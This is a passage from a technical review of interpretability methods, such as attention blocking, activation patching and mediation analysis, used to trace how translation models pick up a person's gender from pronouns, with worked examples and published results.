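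A block closes only the direct link, and only in the chosen layers. The noun may already have picked up the pronoun's gender in an earlier layer, and the residual connection would preserve it. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore blocks a window of neighbouring layers. Even a block in every layer leaves indirect paths open, because "knows" can get the gender from "she" and pass it to "librarian". A researcher could close these paths too by stopping every other token in the encoder from attending to "she". Any remaining effect of the pronoun would then have to come from the decoder attending to the pronoun's own position.

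A translation encoder allows attention in both directions between two words, whereas the decoder-only models in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) allow only one. Blocking attention from "she" to "librarian" is therefore a separate experiment from blocking the reverse direction. It tests whether the pronoun's vector depends on information about the person it refers to.

### Two heads that carry the same information

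Suppose that two heads, A and B, both attend from "librarian" to "she", and that blocking them gives these results:

| | Probability of "la" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "she", nothing blocked | 0.80 | |
| "he" in place of "she" | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| "she", head A blocked | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| "she", head B blocked | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| "she", both blocked | 0.30 | −0.50 |

Blocking either head's link alone removes a twelfth of the total effect, but blocking both removes five sixths. Either head brings in enough information to make the noun feminine, so blocking just one changes little. The small result for head A shows that the model can do without A's link while B's is working, not that A's link contributes little when both are working.

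The pattern also appears in log-odds, so it isn't just a result of probabilities flattening out near 0 and 1. If "la" and "il" are the only options, the log-odds of "la" are 1.39 with nothing blocked, 1.10 with one head blocked and −0.85 with both blocked. Blocking one head lowers the log-odds by 0.29, and blocking both lowers them by 2.23, nearly four times the sum of the separate effects.

With both heads blocked, the probability of "la" is 0.30, still 0.10 higher than in the unblocked "he" sentence. Some gender information may be reaching the output by another route, or 0.30 may be the probability the model assigns for "librarian" when it has no information from a pronoun. Blocking both heads in the "he" sentence would help to distinguish these. If the probability rises to 0.30 there too, the pronoun no longer makes a difference.

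OPUS-MT's 48 encoder heads form 1,128 pairs, and the 192 heads of NLLB-200 or mBART form 18,336. Three or more heads could also jointly carry the effect. A researcher can avoid testing every combination by blocking all the heads and then reopening them one at a time. If reopening A alone brings the probability back to 0.75, A's link is enough to carry most of the effect, even though blocking it alone changed very little.

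### Setting the weight to a chosen value

In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) introduced Modifying Heads, which sets an attention weight to any value between 0 and 1. They studied English pronouns such as "it", whose translation into German or French depends on the noun they refer to, so in the encoder they changed how much the pronoun attends to that noun. In the librarian sentence, the noun instead attends to the pronoun, which is the cue.

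Let $e_{ik}$ be the scaled score between the noun's token $i$ and token $k$, and let $P$ be the set of $|P|$ tokens that make up the pronoun. Modifying Heads replaces the score for each token $j$ in $P$ with

$$\tilde e_{ij}=\log\left(\frac{C}{|P|\,(1-C)}\,S\right),\qquad S=\sum_{k\notin P}\exp(e_{ik})$$

To check that the pronoun's weights add up to $C$, take the exponential of the new score and add it up over the $|P|$ tokens. The total is $CS/(1-C)$. The exponentials of the other tokens' scores still add up to $S$, so the pronoun's share is

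$$\frac{\dfrac{CS}{1-C}}{\dfrac{CS}{1-C}+S}=\frac{CS}{CS+(1-C)S}=C$$

The other tokens share the remaining $1-C$ in the same proportions as before. In the invented row, $S$ is 10:

| | "she" | "librarian" | Other four tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.396 | 0.594 | 1.000 |
| Unmodified | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| C = 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

The formula has no finite value at 0 or 1, but as $C$ approaches 0 it turns into the knockout of Geva and colleagues.

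Mąka and colleagues measured accuracy on contrastive tests, in which the model scores ready-made translations that differ in one word and passes if the correct one scores highest. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three properties of a head. A head attends to a cue if it gives the cue a high average weight. Its attention is necessary if accuracy falls at C = 0.01, and beneficial if accuracy rises at C = 0.99.

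A head can have any of these properties without the others. If a head already gives the pronoun a weight of 0.95, raising the weight to 0.99 can hardly help, however important the link is. A head that normally gives the pronoun little weight might improve the translation when forced to attend to it. This intervention would be useful to someone who wants to fix the model, and it would directly test Manna and colleagues' proposal to guarantee gender cues a minimum weight. But it wouldn't explain how the unmodified model produced "la".

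If accuracy falls at C = 0.99, the cause is unclear, because the noun's weight on itself also falls, from 0.200 to 0.004 in the table, and that loss could be responsible. Mąka and colleagues (2024) therefore ignored falls at 0.99. They also ignored rises at 0.01, which may discard useful evidence, since a consistent rise would suggest that the head's attention to the cue normally misleads the model.

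They also raised the weights in two heads at once, to see how far the improvements overlapped. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the separate gains in accuracy and $g_{AB}$ is the joint gain, the overlap is

$$O=\frac{g_A+g_B-g_{AB}}{g_A+g_B}$$

Two heads that each add 2 points and together add 3 have an overlap of 25%. When the researcher removes links instead, redundancy makes the overlap negative. In the earlier example, the separate losses sum to 0.10 but blocking both heads causes a loss of 0.50, so the formula gives (0.10 − 0.50)/0.10 = −4.

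### Copying a vector from the other sentence

Activation patching runs the model twice. The researcher first runs the "she" sentence and saves the vectors, then runs the "he" sentence and replaces one vector, such as the one for "librarian" after layer 6, with the saved version. The rest of the model continues from there. If the probability of "la" rises from 0.20 to 0.70, the vector carries enough of the difference between the sentences to account for most of the total effect.

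Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying changes what the experiment tests. If the behaviour of interest is writing "la", copying a vector from "she" to "he" tests whether that vector is sufficient to produce "la", while copying from "he" to "she" tests whether the original vector is necessary to maintain that behaviour.

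Suppose that the encoder's final vectors for "librarian" and "she" both carry the pronoun's gender. Patching the noun's vector would then give these results, depending on what the decoder uses:

| The decoder writes "la" if | "she" version of the noun's vector in the "he" sentence | "he" version of the noun's vector in the "she" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| either vector is feminine | "il" becomes "la" | "la" stays |
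| both vectors are feminine | "il" stays | "la" becomes "il" |
| the noun's vector is feminine | "il" becomes "la" | "la" becomes "il" |
| the pronoun's vector is feminine | "il" stays | "la" stays |

Neither direction alone distinguishes all four cases. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. The second row is a counterexample, because the noun's vector carries the gender and the decoder uses it, but the patch doesn't change the output while the pronoun's vector is still masculine.

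Patching the pronoun's vector estimates a different effect at each layer. Before the first layer, it is equivalent to swapping the pronoun, so it has the full effect of 0.60. After a later layer, it changes only what other tokens or the decoder read from the pronoun afterwards. If patching the pronoun's vector has an effect of 0.50 after layer 2 and 0.10 after layer 4, while the effect of patching the noun's vector rises from 0.05 to 0.45, then the gender information probably moved to the noun in layers 3 and 4. Blocking attention heads in those layers could show which ones moved it.

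Replacing every final encoder vector at once should also give exactly 0.60, because the decoder receives nothing else from the English sentence, so this is a good check on the code. If the tokenizer splits the noun, the researcher needs to copy the vectors of all its pieces, or some information about the old gender may remain.

An effect from the noun's vector supports the idea that the decoder reads gender there, but the gender could have reached the noun through "knows". Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for later stages of an investigation, can distinguish these possibilities by letting a change affect only one target component. For example, one head could receive the "he" version of the pronoun's value vector when it computes its output for "librarian", while every other head still receives the "she" version. The attention weights would stay the same, so any change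 in the article would come from what passed through that link. Of these experiments, this one most directly tests the interpretation of a bright square in the maps of Manna and colleagues.

### Direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues borrowed their terms from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, called a mediator, from the rest. For example, a drug might cure a disease directly, but it might also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, a mediator that affects the disease too.

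In the librarian sentence, let the mediator be the noun's final encoder vector, and write $Y(x,m)$ for the probability of "la" when the sentence contains pronoun $x$ and the mediator has the value $m$. If $M_{\text{she}}$ and $M_{\text{he}}$ are the mediator's values in the two sentences, then the total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\text{TE}=Y(\text{she},M_{\text{she}})-Y(\text{he},M_{\text{he}})$$

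$$\text{NDE}=Y(\text{she},M_{\text{he}})-Y(\text{he},M_{\text{he}})$$

$$\text{NIE}=Y(\text{he},M_{\text{she}})-Y(\text{he},M_{\text{he}})$$

The direct effect is the change in output when the pronoun is swapped but the noun's vector is held at its old value. It includes every route from the pronoun to the output except the one through that vector. The indirect effect is the change in output when the pronoun stays the same but the noun's vector is replaced, here by patching the vector from the "she" sentence into the "he" sentence. The reverse patch measures the total effect minus the natural direct effect.

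The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if changing the noun's vector has the same effect with either pronoun. If either vector alone is enough to produce "la", each effect is 0.60, the same as the total. If producing "la" takes both vectors, each effect is zero.

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to GPT-2, a family of English language models from 2019. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They divided the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation by that of the stereotypical one, and measured the proportional change in this ratio when "he" replaced "she". The mediators were the attention weights from the pronoun to the words before it.

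The total effect was 0.25 in the small GPT-2 and 1.05 in the largest, compared with 0.07 in a small model with random weights. These figures exclude WinoBias examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the rest. Without this filter, the effect in the small GPT-2 was about 0.12.

In the small model, changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the indirect effect of changing all of them. The first six heads that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a selection that left them out could reach the same total with only a few heads.

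Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed by at most 11.3% from the effect of changing them all together. Heads are therefore not always as redundant as A and B. For individual neurons, tested on simpler prompts such as "The nurse said that", the separate effects in the small model added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Part of this gap may come from measuring effects with a ratio. If two neurons each independently triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine and have an effect of 8.

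These results can't be carried over to translation encoders. GPT-2 had to use stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun referred to, whereas a translation model should use the pronoun to override them. When Vig and colleagues replaced a head's attention weights, they left its value vectors unchanged, so their measure would miss a gender difference that comes from those vectors. For the librarian sentence, the noun's vector or the head's whole output would be a better mediator.

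### What can distort the result

An intervention can put the model in a state that no real sentence produces. If an intervention gives one token a weight of 0.99 in a head that normally spreads its attention, the head may never have produced such a weight itself, and later layers may respond to the strange vector instead of to the missing or added gender. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to setting activations to zero, partly because the replacement comes from a real sentence. But patching can also create an unfamiliar mixture, here a feminine "librarian" in a sentence that contains "he".

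The size of an effect also depends on the replacement value. In the invented example, the gender coordinate is +2 for "she" and −2 for "he". For "she", setting the coordinate to zero removes the gender, and using the value from "he" reverses it. Using the average over a dataset in which 70% of the pronouns are masculine gives −0.8, a mild masculine signal. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the replacement method or the output measure could lead to very different conclusions about which components matter.

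Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose testing a range of values instead. Applied to the noun's vector, their scale would be

$$x(\lambda)=\frac{x_{\text{she}}+x_{\text{he}}}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x_{\text{she}}-x_{\text{he}})$$

The vector has its "she" value at λ = 1, its "he" value at λ = −1, and the midpoint of the two at λ = 0. Plotting the probability of "la" against λ would show whether that probability changes gradually or jumps at a threshold.

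Other parts of the model may compensate for a change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to make up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%, which leaves about 30% of the effect visible. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in models of various families and sizes. The compensation was incomplete on average but varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

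Ahmad and colleagues argue that a model can partly offset the removal of a component without a separate repair mechanism. If one component adds 3 points to the right answer and a later one always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, removing the first lowers the score by only 2, because the subtraction of 1 disappears too. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded in proportion to the change in the first, 52 of them in the opposite direction. They had selected components whose weights were visibly linked to words for truth or falsity, so the pattern may be less common in other components.

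In this example, 3 is what the component adds directly and 2 is how much the answer depends on it, so both numbers are correct. Heads A and B pose a different problem, because the effect of blocking A depends on whether B is working. Testing heads in groups as well as individually helps with this problem.

The output measure can hide an effect or exaggerate it. If a block lowers the probability of "la" from 0.80 to 0.55, the model still writes "la" and accuracy doesn't change. Changes in probability also depend on the starting value. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.005 only to about 0.036. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend comparing several measures and relying most on the difference between the two answers' scores before the softmax. That difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model may lower the score of "il"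 and look like a gain for "la". Reporting the two scores separately would reveal this.

The results for the encoder models that Vig and colleagues tested depended on how the continuations were scored. In a large version of BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method and spread out under another.

Controls can help separate the loss of a specific link from general disruption. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* compares the effect of blocking attention to an item from an identity associated with it to the effect of blocking attention to that item from an unassociated identity. For gender, the matching control would block attention from "analyst" to "she" in the same head. Another control would block attention from "librarian" to a word that normally receives a similar weight. If these blocks lower the probability of "la" as much as blocking attention from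 "librarian" to "she" does, the result isn't specific to that link.

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If blocking a head lowers the probability of "la" by 0.30 in half of the sentences and raises it by 0.30 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the head matters in every sentence. Mąka and colleagues (2026) estimated how accuracy would respond to small changes in attention at different values of C. The estimates for single examples sometimes switched between positive and negative, but the totals over the dataset changed smoothly. Plotting the effect for each sentence, and separating professions by stereotype, would show whether a small average comes from opposite effects.

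Patching also detects only what differs between the two sentences. Swapping "she" for "he" can reveal where the model represents gender, but patching would miss a component that links the pronoun to the librarian if that component works the same way in both sentences. Finding that component requires a pair in which the gender stays the same and the referent changes. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow contrasts like these to find candidate components, then testing them on a wider range of sentences.

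The final check is to replace everything outside the proposed mechanism and see whether the behaviour survives. For a head suspected of carrying gender to "librarian", the researcher would run the "she" sentence but give every other path from the pronoun the value it has in the "he" sentence. If the model still writes "la", and the result holds across many professions and sentence structures, that head's link is enough to carry the gender.

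## What tests on translation models have found

In 2024, Mąka and colleagues changed attention weights in an English-German version of OPUS-MT and in the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 to study how these models translate pronouns such as "it". German uses "sie" for a lamp ("die Lampe") and "er" for a table ("der Tisch"), so the correct translation of "it" depends on which noun it stands for.

### Changing attention from a pronoun to its noun

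The noun a pronoun refers to is often in an earlier sentence, so Mąka and colleagues fine-tuned OPUS-MT to translate with up to one or up to three preceding sentences as context, and NLLB-200 with up to one. They also tested both models without this fine-tuning, using only examples in which the noun and the pronoun are in the same sentence.

The German test has 12,000 examples from subtitles, each with three candidate translations that differ in the pronoun. The French test has 14,000 examples with two candidates each. Before any intervention, the models chose the right candidate in 78% to 81% of the German examples and 92% to 95% of the French ones.

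For each head, Mąka and colleagues set the weight on a chosen link to 0.01 or 0.99 and measured the accuracy again. In the encoder, the link runs from the English pronoun to the English noun. In cross-attention, it runs from the German pronoun to either of those English words, and in the decoder, from the German pronoun to the German noun. These were the most notable heads in OPUS-MT:

| Head | Link | Average weight before the change | Gain in accuracy at 0.99 (percentage points) |
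|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 6, head 1 | English pronoun to English noun | High | 1.6 with three context sentences |
| Encoder, layer 2, head 8 | English pronoun to English noun | Low | Up to 2 |
| Cross-attention, layer 5, head 1 | German pronoun to English pronoun | High | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Decoder, layer 6, head 4 | German pronoun to German noun | High | 5.2 to 7.2 |

Of the 48 encoder heads, only head 1 in layer 6 gave the noun a high average weight. Setting that weight to 0.01 lowered accuracy in all three versions of the model. Someone reading an attention map would therefore have found a head that matters, but would have missed head 8 in layer 2, which improved the translations when forced to attend to the noun. The decoder head had a much larger effect than either, and setting its weight to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

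In NLLB-200's encoder, high attention weights were a poor guide to which heads affected accuracy. On the German test, one of the 192 encoder heads, head 4 in layer 12, gave the noun a high average weight, but setting that weight to 0.99 or 0.01 had no noticeable effect. On the French test, at least four encoder heads gave the noun high weights, and none of them affected accuracy either. French accuracy was already too high for the 0.99 setting to raise it much, but the 0.01 setting could have lowered it substantially.

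The tests found more NLLB-200 encoder heads in use for French than for German, but this must be because the English sentences in the two tests differed. The encoder receives only the English text and a code for English, so its output doesn't depend on the target language. The fine-tuned model also has one encoder for both directions. An averaged attention map for gender could likewise change with the test sentences, even if the model stayed the same.

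Mąka and colleagues also checked whether a head's weight tended to be higher when the model was right. Manna and colleagues could not make this comparison because they kept only the accurate pairs. In OPUS-MT, the best decoder head had a correlation above 0.3 between its weight and success. But across all heads, the correlations only partly matched the effects of the interventions, and some heads with a low correlation had a large effect when changed. Comparing successes with failures is therefore better than looking only at successes, but it can't replace an intervention.

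### How far this applies to the librarian

The encoder may matter less for translating "it" than for translating "librarian". The gender of "sie" or "er" comes from the German noun, and the tests supplied the correct German context, so the decoder could get the gender from it. The encoder could help identify which noun "it" refers to, but English nouns such as "lamp" have no grammatical gender. In the librarian sentence, the English pronoun indicates the gender, and no Italian word shows it before the article. Small effects in the tested encoders therefore don't imply that attention from "librarian" to "she" has little effect.

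The direction is also reversed, because Mąka and colleagues modified the pronoun's attention to the noun. In the librarian example, that link would matter mainly if the decoder gets gender from the pronoun's position.

Manna and colleagues call for a causal test of their encoder results. Mąka and colleagues have released their code, and the same intervention could be applied to the English-Italian OPUS-MT with the two words exchanged. Setting the weight from the profession noun to the pronoun to 0.01 in the prominent layer-2 head would show whether accurate pairs start to fail. The probability of "la" would be a more sensitive measure than the number of accurate pairs, since OPUS-MT has only about 97.

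### Training a head to attend more

Forcing a head to give a word a weight of 0.99 is an artificial change, so Mąka and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the same behaviour. They trained only the query and key parameters of selected heads in OPUS-MT, using 8,347 examples with labelled pronouns and nouns. The training target was the set of scores that forcing the weight would have produced.

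Training the best decoder head raised accuracy on examples within a single sentence from 81.5% to 86.4%, close to the 87.2% reached by forcing the weight. BLEU hardly changed, at 32.39 compared with 32.42. With three context sentences, training raised accuracy by 3.0 points, while forcing the weight raised it by 7.2. Mąka and colleagues suggest that training may have helped less here because the training data contained few examples in which the noun was two or more sentences away.

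These results make the proposal by Manna and colleagues to fine-tune gender heads more credible, but they also show that the choice of head matters. Mąka and colleagues chose heads where intervention had already improved accuracy. They trained heads in the decoder and in cross-attention, so the results don't show that training an encoder head would work. Manna and colleagues had only average attention as evidence, and in NLLB-200, choosing encoder heads by average attention would have selected several with no measurable effect.

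### Fifty scenarios in language models

In their September 2026 study, Mąka and colleagues moved to decoder-only models. They tested EuroLLM with 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and Gemma 3 with 1 billion, all small by current standards. The models translated from English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

Besides the gender of pronouns, the study covers three other choices that depend on context. One is formality, such as "du" or "Sie" for "you" in German. Another is which verb to use when English has only an auxiliary, as in "Yes, I did", but the other language needs a full verb. The third, tested only in Polish and Russian, is which ending to give a noun when English omits the verb that would determine it. The team tested each of the three smaller models on 14 combinations of language and task. They tested EuroLLM 9B on eight, leaving out formality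 and noun endings. The four models together give 50 scenarios.

EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, each with ten possible links, so testing every combination on the German pronoun examples would take 13,440 runs and 5,824 GPU hours. Mąka and colleagues therefore used gradients to find the most promising combinations and ran the intervention only on those, which cut the time to 175 GPU hours.

### How gradients pick the heads

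The method starts from a measure of error. For each example, let $P(\text{right})$ be the model's probability for the correct word and $P(\text{wrong})$ its highest probability for an incorrect candidate. In the version they used, the loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\ P(\text{wrong})-P(\text{right})\big)$$

If the model gives "er" 0.45 and the correct "sie" 0.30, the loss is 0.15. If "sie" is ahead, the loss is zero. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes how a model's parameters should change in training, then computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight $a_{ij}$. The score for a head and a link averages this response over the examples $D$:

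$$G=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\ \max_{i,j}\left(-\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial a_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the tokens of the two linked words. The minus sign makes the score positive when more attention would reduce the loss. If the derivative is −0.2, raising the weight by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.02, for example from 0.15 to 0.13.

Examples that the model gets right have no loss, so they add nothing to the score. The method therefore favors heads that could correct the model's errors, which aren't necessarily the heads that help it translate correctly. A head that supplies the right gender in every correct translation could score zero.

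For each scenario on pronouns or auxiliaries, Mąka and colleagues then set the weight to 0.99 for the 3% of combinations with the highest scores. They did the same for the 0.3% with the highest average attention, because the gradients might not identify heads that attend strongly to a word without helping the model.

### Average attention and gains in accuracy

To check the method, Mąka and colleagues ran the full set of interventions on the three smaller models. They correlated the change in accuracy at 0.99 with average attention and with the gradient score. These are the rank correlations for German pronouns, with up to five context sentences:

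| | EuroLLM 1.7B | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention, all combinations | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Gradient score, all combinations | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Average attention, only combinations that raised accuracy | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Gradient score, only combinations that raised accuracy | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Among the interventions that raised accuracy, those on heads with more attention had slightly smaller gains, partly because a head that already gives a word a weight of 0.9 has little room to increase it. The comparison therefore shows that average attention can't be used to find heads worth strengthening, but it is weaker evidence on whether average attention can be used to find the heads a model relies on. Testing that would require lowering the weights.

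The gradient score did much better among the combinations where accuracy rose. Over all combinations it was weak, and in EuroLLM 1.7B it was no better than average attention. Setting the chosen weight to 0.99 can lower accuracy because other words lose attention. The derivative misses this effect because it treats the chosen weight as if it could change by itself.

### High attention without an effect

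Head 9 in layer 14 of EuroLLM 1.7B, which Mąka and colleagues call 14-9, shows why lowering the weights is a useful test. The head had a high average weight when the model was about to produce a translated pronoun, but raising the weight to 0.99 gave no improvement. They considered the possibility that the head was already contributing as much as it could. If so, accuracy should fall when the weight drops below its usual value and stay the same when the weight rises above it.

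Researchers set the attention weight to eleven values between 0.01 and 0.99 and repeated this for pronouns in all four languages. Accuracy did not change significantly at any value. On the German test, it fell a little more at low values than in the other languages, but stayed within the unmodified model's 99% confidence interval of 84.8% ± 0.8 points. Head 24-9, which attends strongly in the task with auxiliaries, also had no significant effect.

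An interval of ±0.8 points, or about 96 of the 12,000 examples, could hide a small effect. Because the same examples were used with and without the change, counting how many went from right to wrong and from wrong to right would be more sensitive. The results still rule out a fall close to the ten points that followed from lowering the best decoder head in OPUS-MT.

Mąka and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant heads. Head 15-9 also attends to the English pronoun when the model is producing the pronoun's translation, and it might supply the same information when 14-9 can't. This is a hypothesis, and the results would look the same if 14-9 played no role in gender. Lowering both heads' weights at once could help distinguish the two explanations, although a third head might still supply the information.

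The exact position each head attends to suggests another possible explanation. The study distinguishes a word's own position from the position at which the model predicts that word, one token earlier. Head 14-9 attends to the earlier position, while 15-9 attends to the position of the pronoun itself. In a decoder-only model, the vector one token before "it" can't contain any information from "it". That vector may contain information about the noun in the previous sentence, but the head might equally use the vector to track its place in the English sentence.

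In the 2024 study, Mąka and colleagues raised the weights of two helpful heads together and found that less than 30% of the heads' separate gains overlapped. They concluded that redundancy was limited, but their experiment tested whether two heads can correct different errors. A model whose heads do so could still fit the redundancy hypothesis for 14-9, which is that one head can preserve a correct translation when another stops contributing.

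### Heads that help with several tasks

Other heads in EuroLLM 1.7B did improve the translations. In a version of the German test with one context sentence, where the model started at 83.1%, Mąka and colleagues compared forcing a head's weight to 0.99 with training the head to attend more:

| Head | Attention from the German pronoun to | Gain from forcing the weight | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
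| 19-4 | the German noun | 2.84 points | 2.72 points |
| 18-6 | the German noun | 3.00 points | 2.25 points |
| 18-6 | the position before the German noun | 2.64 points | 1.95 points |
| 21-15 | the English pronoun | 3.58 points | 1.00 point |

Head 21-15 had the largest gain under intervention and the smallest gain after training. An intervention can thus reveal a useful link that the head does not easily learn through training.

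Head 18-6 also helped with other links, languages and tasks, and each of the other models had at least one such "general-purpose" head. A head that improves accuracy on gender therefore doesn't necessarily specialise in gender. For pronouns, the heads with the highest average attention were largely the same across the four languages in EuroLLM 1.7B, but the heads that raised accuracy overlapped much less. An attention pattern that recurs across languages therefore doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because its effects on translation may differ between languages.

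In a task outside translation, EuroLLM 1.7B had to complete sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the house. Anna gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Tom". The model almost always chose the right name, whose score before the softmax was on average 5.26 higher than the wrong name's. Strangely, the most effective intervention made head 20-14 attend to the first "Anna", the wrong name, when the model was about to write the missing name. This increased the right name's lead by more than 57%.

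More attention to the wrong name made the right name more likely. The head may lower the score of the name it attends to, which would help the model avoid repeating it. Whatever the cause, a high weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean the word makes a matching output more likely. A head that attends from "librarian" to "she" could in principle move the noun's vector away from the feminine.

None of these four models has an encoder, and "librarian" can't attend to a later "she" in any of them. The closest case within the English text is head 11-1 in EuroLLM 1.7B, which has a high weight from the English pronoun back to its noun. Raising that weight didn't improve pronoun accuracy. The results are more directly relevant to the two heads in layer 15 of the Tower models, where Manna and colleagues found that the Italian noun attends to the English pronoun. Head 14-9 attends to nearly the same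 place at a similar stage of translation, and the model didn't need it.

### Gender in a French-English encoder

Wisniewski and colleagues (2021) experimented with the gender of people, as in the librarian sentence, by translating French sentences such as "L'actrice a terminé son travail" into English ("The actress has finished her work"). "Son" agrees with "travail", so it is the same whether the worker is a man or a woman. To choose between "his" and "her", the model has to use the gender of the noun "actrice" or of its article.

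They generated 3,394 sentences of this form from a list of French professions, with equal numbers of men and women. They trained a Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers on 4.8 million sentence pairs. It produced the right pronoun in 78.5% of the masculine sentences but only 26.3% of the feminine ones.

To find out where the encoder stores gender, researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the subject's gender from the vector of a single later word. With the vector for "son", the classifier was right 80.6% of the time after the first layer and 90.0% after the last. It reached 91.0% with the verb "a" and 85.1% even with the end marker. Classifiers trained on random labels scored about 50%.

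In a second study, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, changed the French sentences to see how well this information survives. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for the vector of "son":

| French sentence | Layer 1 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| Article replaced by "chaque" (each), which has one form for both genders | 65.7% | 70.4% |
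| Adjective with a masculine or feminine form added after the noun | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Clause without gender placed between subject and verb | 68.8% | 90.5% |
| Clause about "cette femme" (this woman) placed there instead | 69.3% | 89.1% |

Separating the subject from "son" lowered accuracy in the first layer but not in the last. The encoder can therefore carry gender information across a longer distance if it has several layers. Adding a clause about another person also made little difference, which suggests that the encoder does more than copy the nearest gender.

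The drop in accuracy after "chaque" is partly unavoidable. About 32% of the sentences contain a noun with one form for both genders. Without the article, a classifier can do no better than chance on these sentences, which limits its overall accuracy to about 84%. The actual accuracy is nearly 14 points lower. In the original sentences, neither the noun nor the article marks gender in 7.9% of cases, so the limit is 96%, and the classifier comes within six points of it.

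These results make the encoder route for the librarian plausible, since they show that a translation encoder can carry a person's gender from one word to many others. They don't show which attention heads do this. They also concern gender that spreads from a noun or article to later words. In the librarian sentence, gender would have to spread from a pronoun back to an earlier noun that may have its own strong gender bias.

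### Replacing the vector of one word

A classifier can find information that the decoder doesn't use. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues had already tried to test whether translation models use the information they encode. They changed the values of individual neurons in recurrent models, an earlier design than the Transformer, and looked for changes in features such as tense and gender. They had more success with tense than with gender. This was an early intervention on gender in translation, but it didn't involve attention weights or trace gender from one word to another.

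In 2021, Wisniewski and colleagues replaced the encoder's whole final vector for the French word "son" in every test sentence and left all the other vectors alone. They expected this vector to matter most because the decoder translates "son" as "his" or "her". One replacement came from a sentence about a male postman, another from a sentence about a female pharmacist, and the third was the average over the whole test set.

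| Vector for "son" | "her" | "his" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.4% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| Average | 13.2% | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| From the postman sentence | 13.8% | 57.0% | 29.2% |
| From the pharmacist sentence | 17.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% |

The pharmacist's feminine version of this vector raised the share of "her" by only 3.9 points, and "his" hardly fell. The net gain came almost entirely from translations that had previously contained neither pronoun, for example because they used "its". If the decoder took the gender mainly from this vector, the pharmacist's version should have produced "her" almost everywhere, and the postman's should have removed "her".

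Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that the choice between "his" and "her" depends on information from several source vectors, which fits their finding that all the other source vectors contain gender information too. When the vector for "son" is feminine but those for the article, noun and verb are still masculine, the decoder still receives masculine information from several vectors, which would explain why it keeps "his". Replacing groups of vectors together would test this explanation.

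The model got only about a quarter of the feminine sentences right, which complicates the result because it may have made little use of gender from any source. A system from the European Commission chose the right pronoun in 90.9% of the same sentences, but Wisniewski and colleagues did not intervene on it. They also counted words in the translations rather than measuring probabilities, so the table does not show any effect too small to change the pronoun.

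The equivalent experiment on the librarian example would patch the encoder's final vector for "librarian". A small effect on the Italian article would be evidence against the idea that the noun's vector carries the decisive information. It wouldn't show that the vector lacked gender information, because the classifier detected gender in the vector for "son" in 90% of cases, and that vector still had little effect.

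### What the French sentence adds

In the 2022 study, Wisniewski and colleagues also compared the translation model with a language model that sees only the English. They gave both models the start of the correct English sentence, such as "The film-maker has finished", and compared the probabilities each model assigned to "his" and "her". Since English profession nouns seldom show gender, the language model had little evidence for choosing between the two. It consistently gave "his" the higher probability, and "his" was twice as common as "her" in the training text.

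Seeing the French sentence raised the probabilities of both pronouns, because "son" shows that a possessive is likely. It usually raised "his" more, except in sentences with the feminine article "la", and even there the translation model had no clear preference for "her". The French affects the choice, but often not enough to overcome the default. This is consistent with the high Prior Bias that Manna and colleagues measured in their decoder-only models.

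The language model and the translation model were trained separately, so some of the difference between them may come from training rather than from the French sentence. Wisniewski and colleagues mention that hiding the French words from the translation model when it predicts the pronoun would avoid this problem. That test would still measure the effect of the whole sentence, not of any single attention weight.

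### Rare nouns in several pieces

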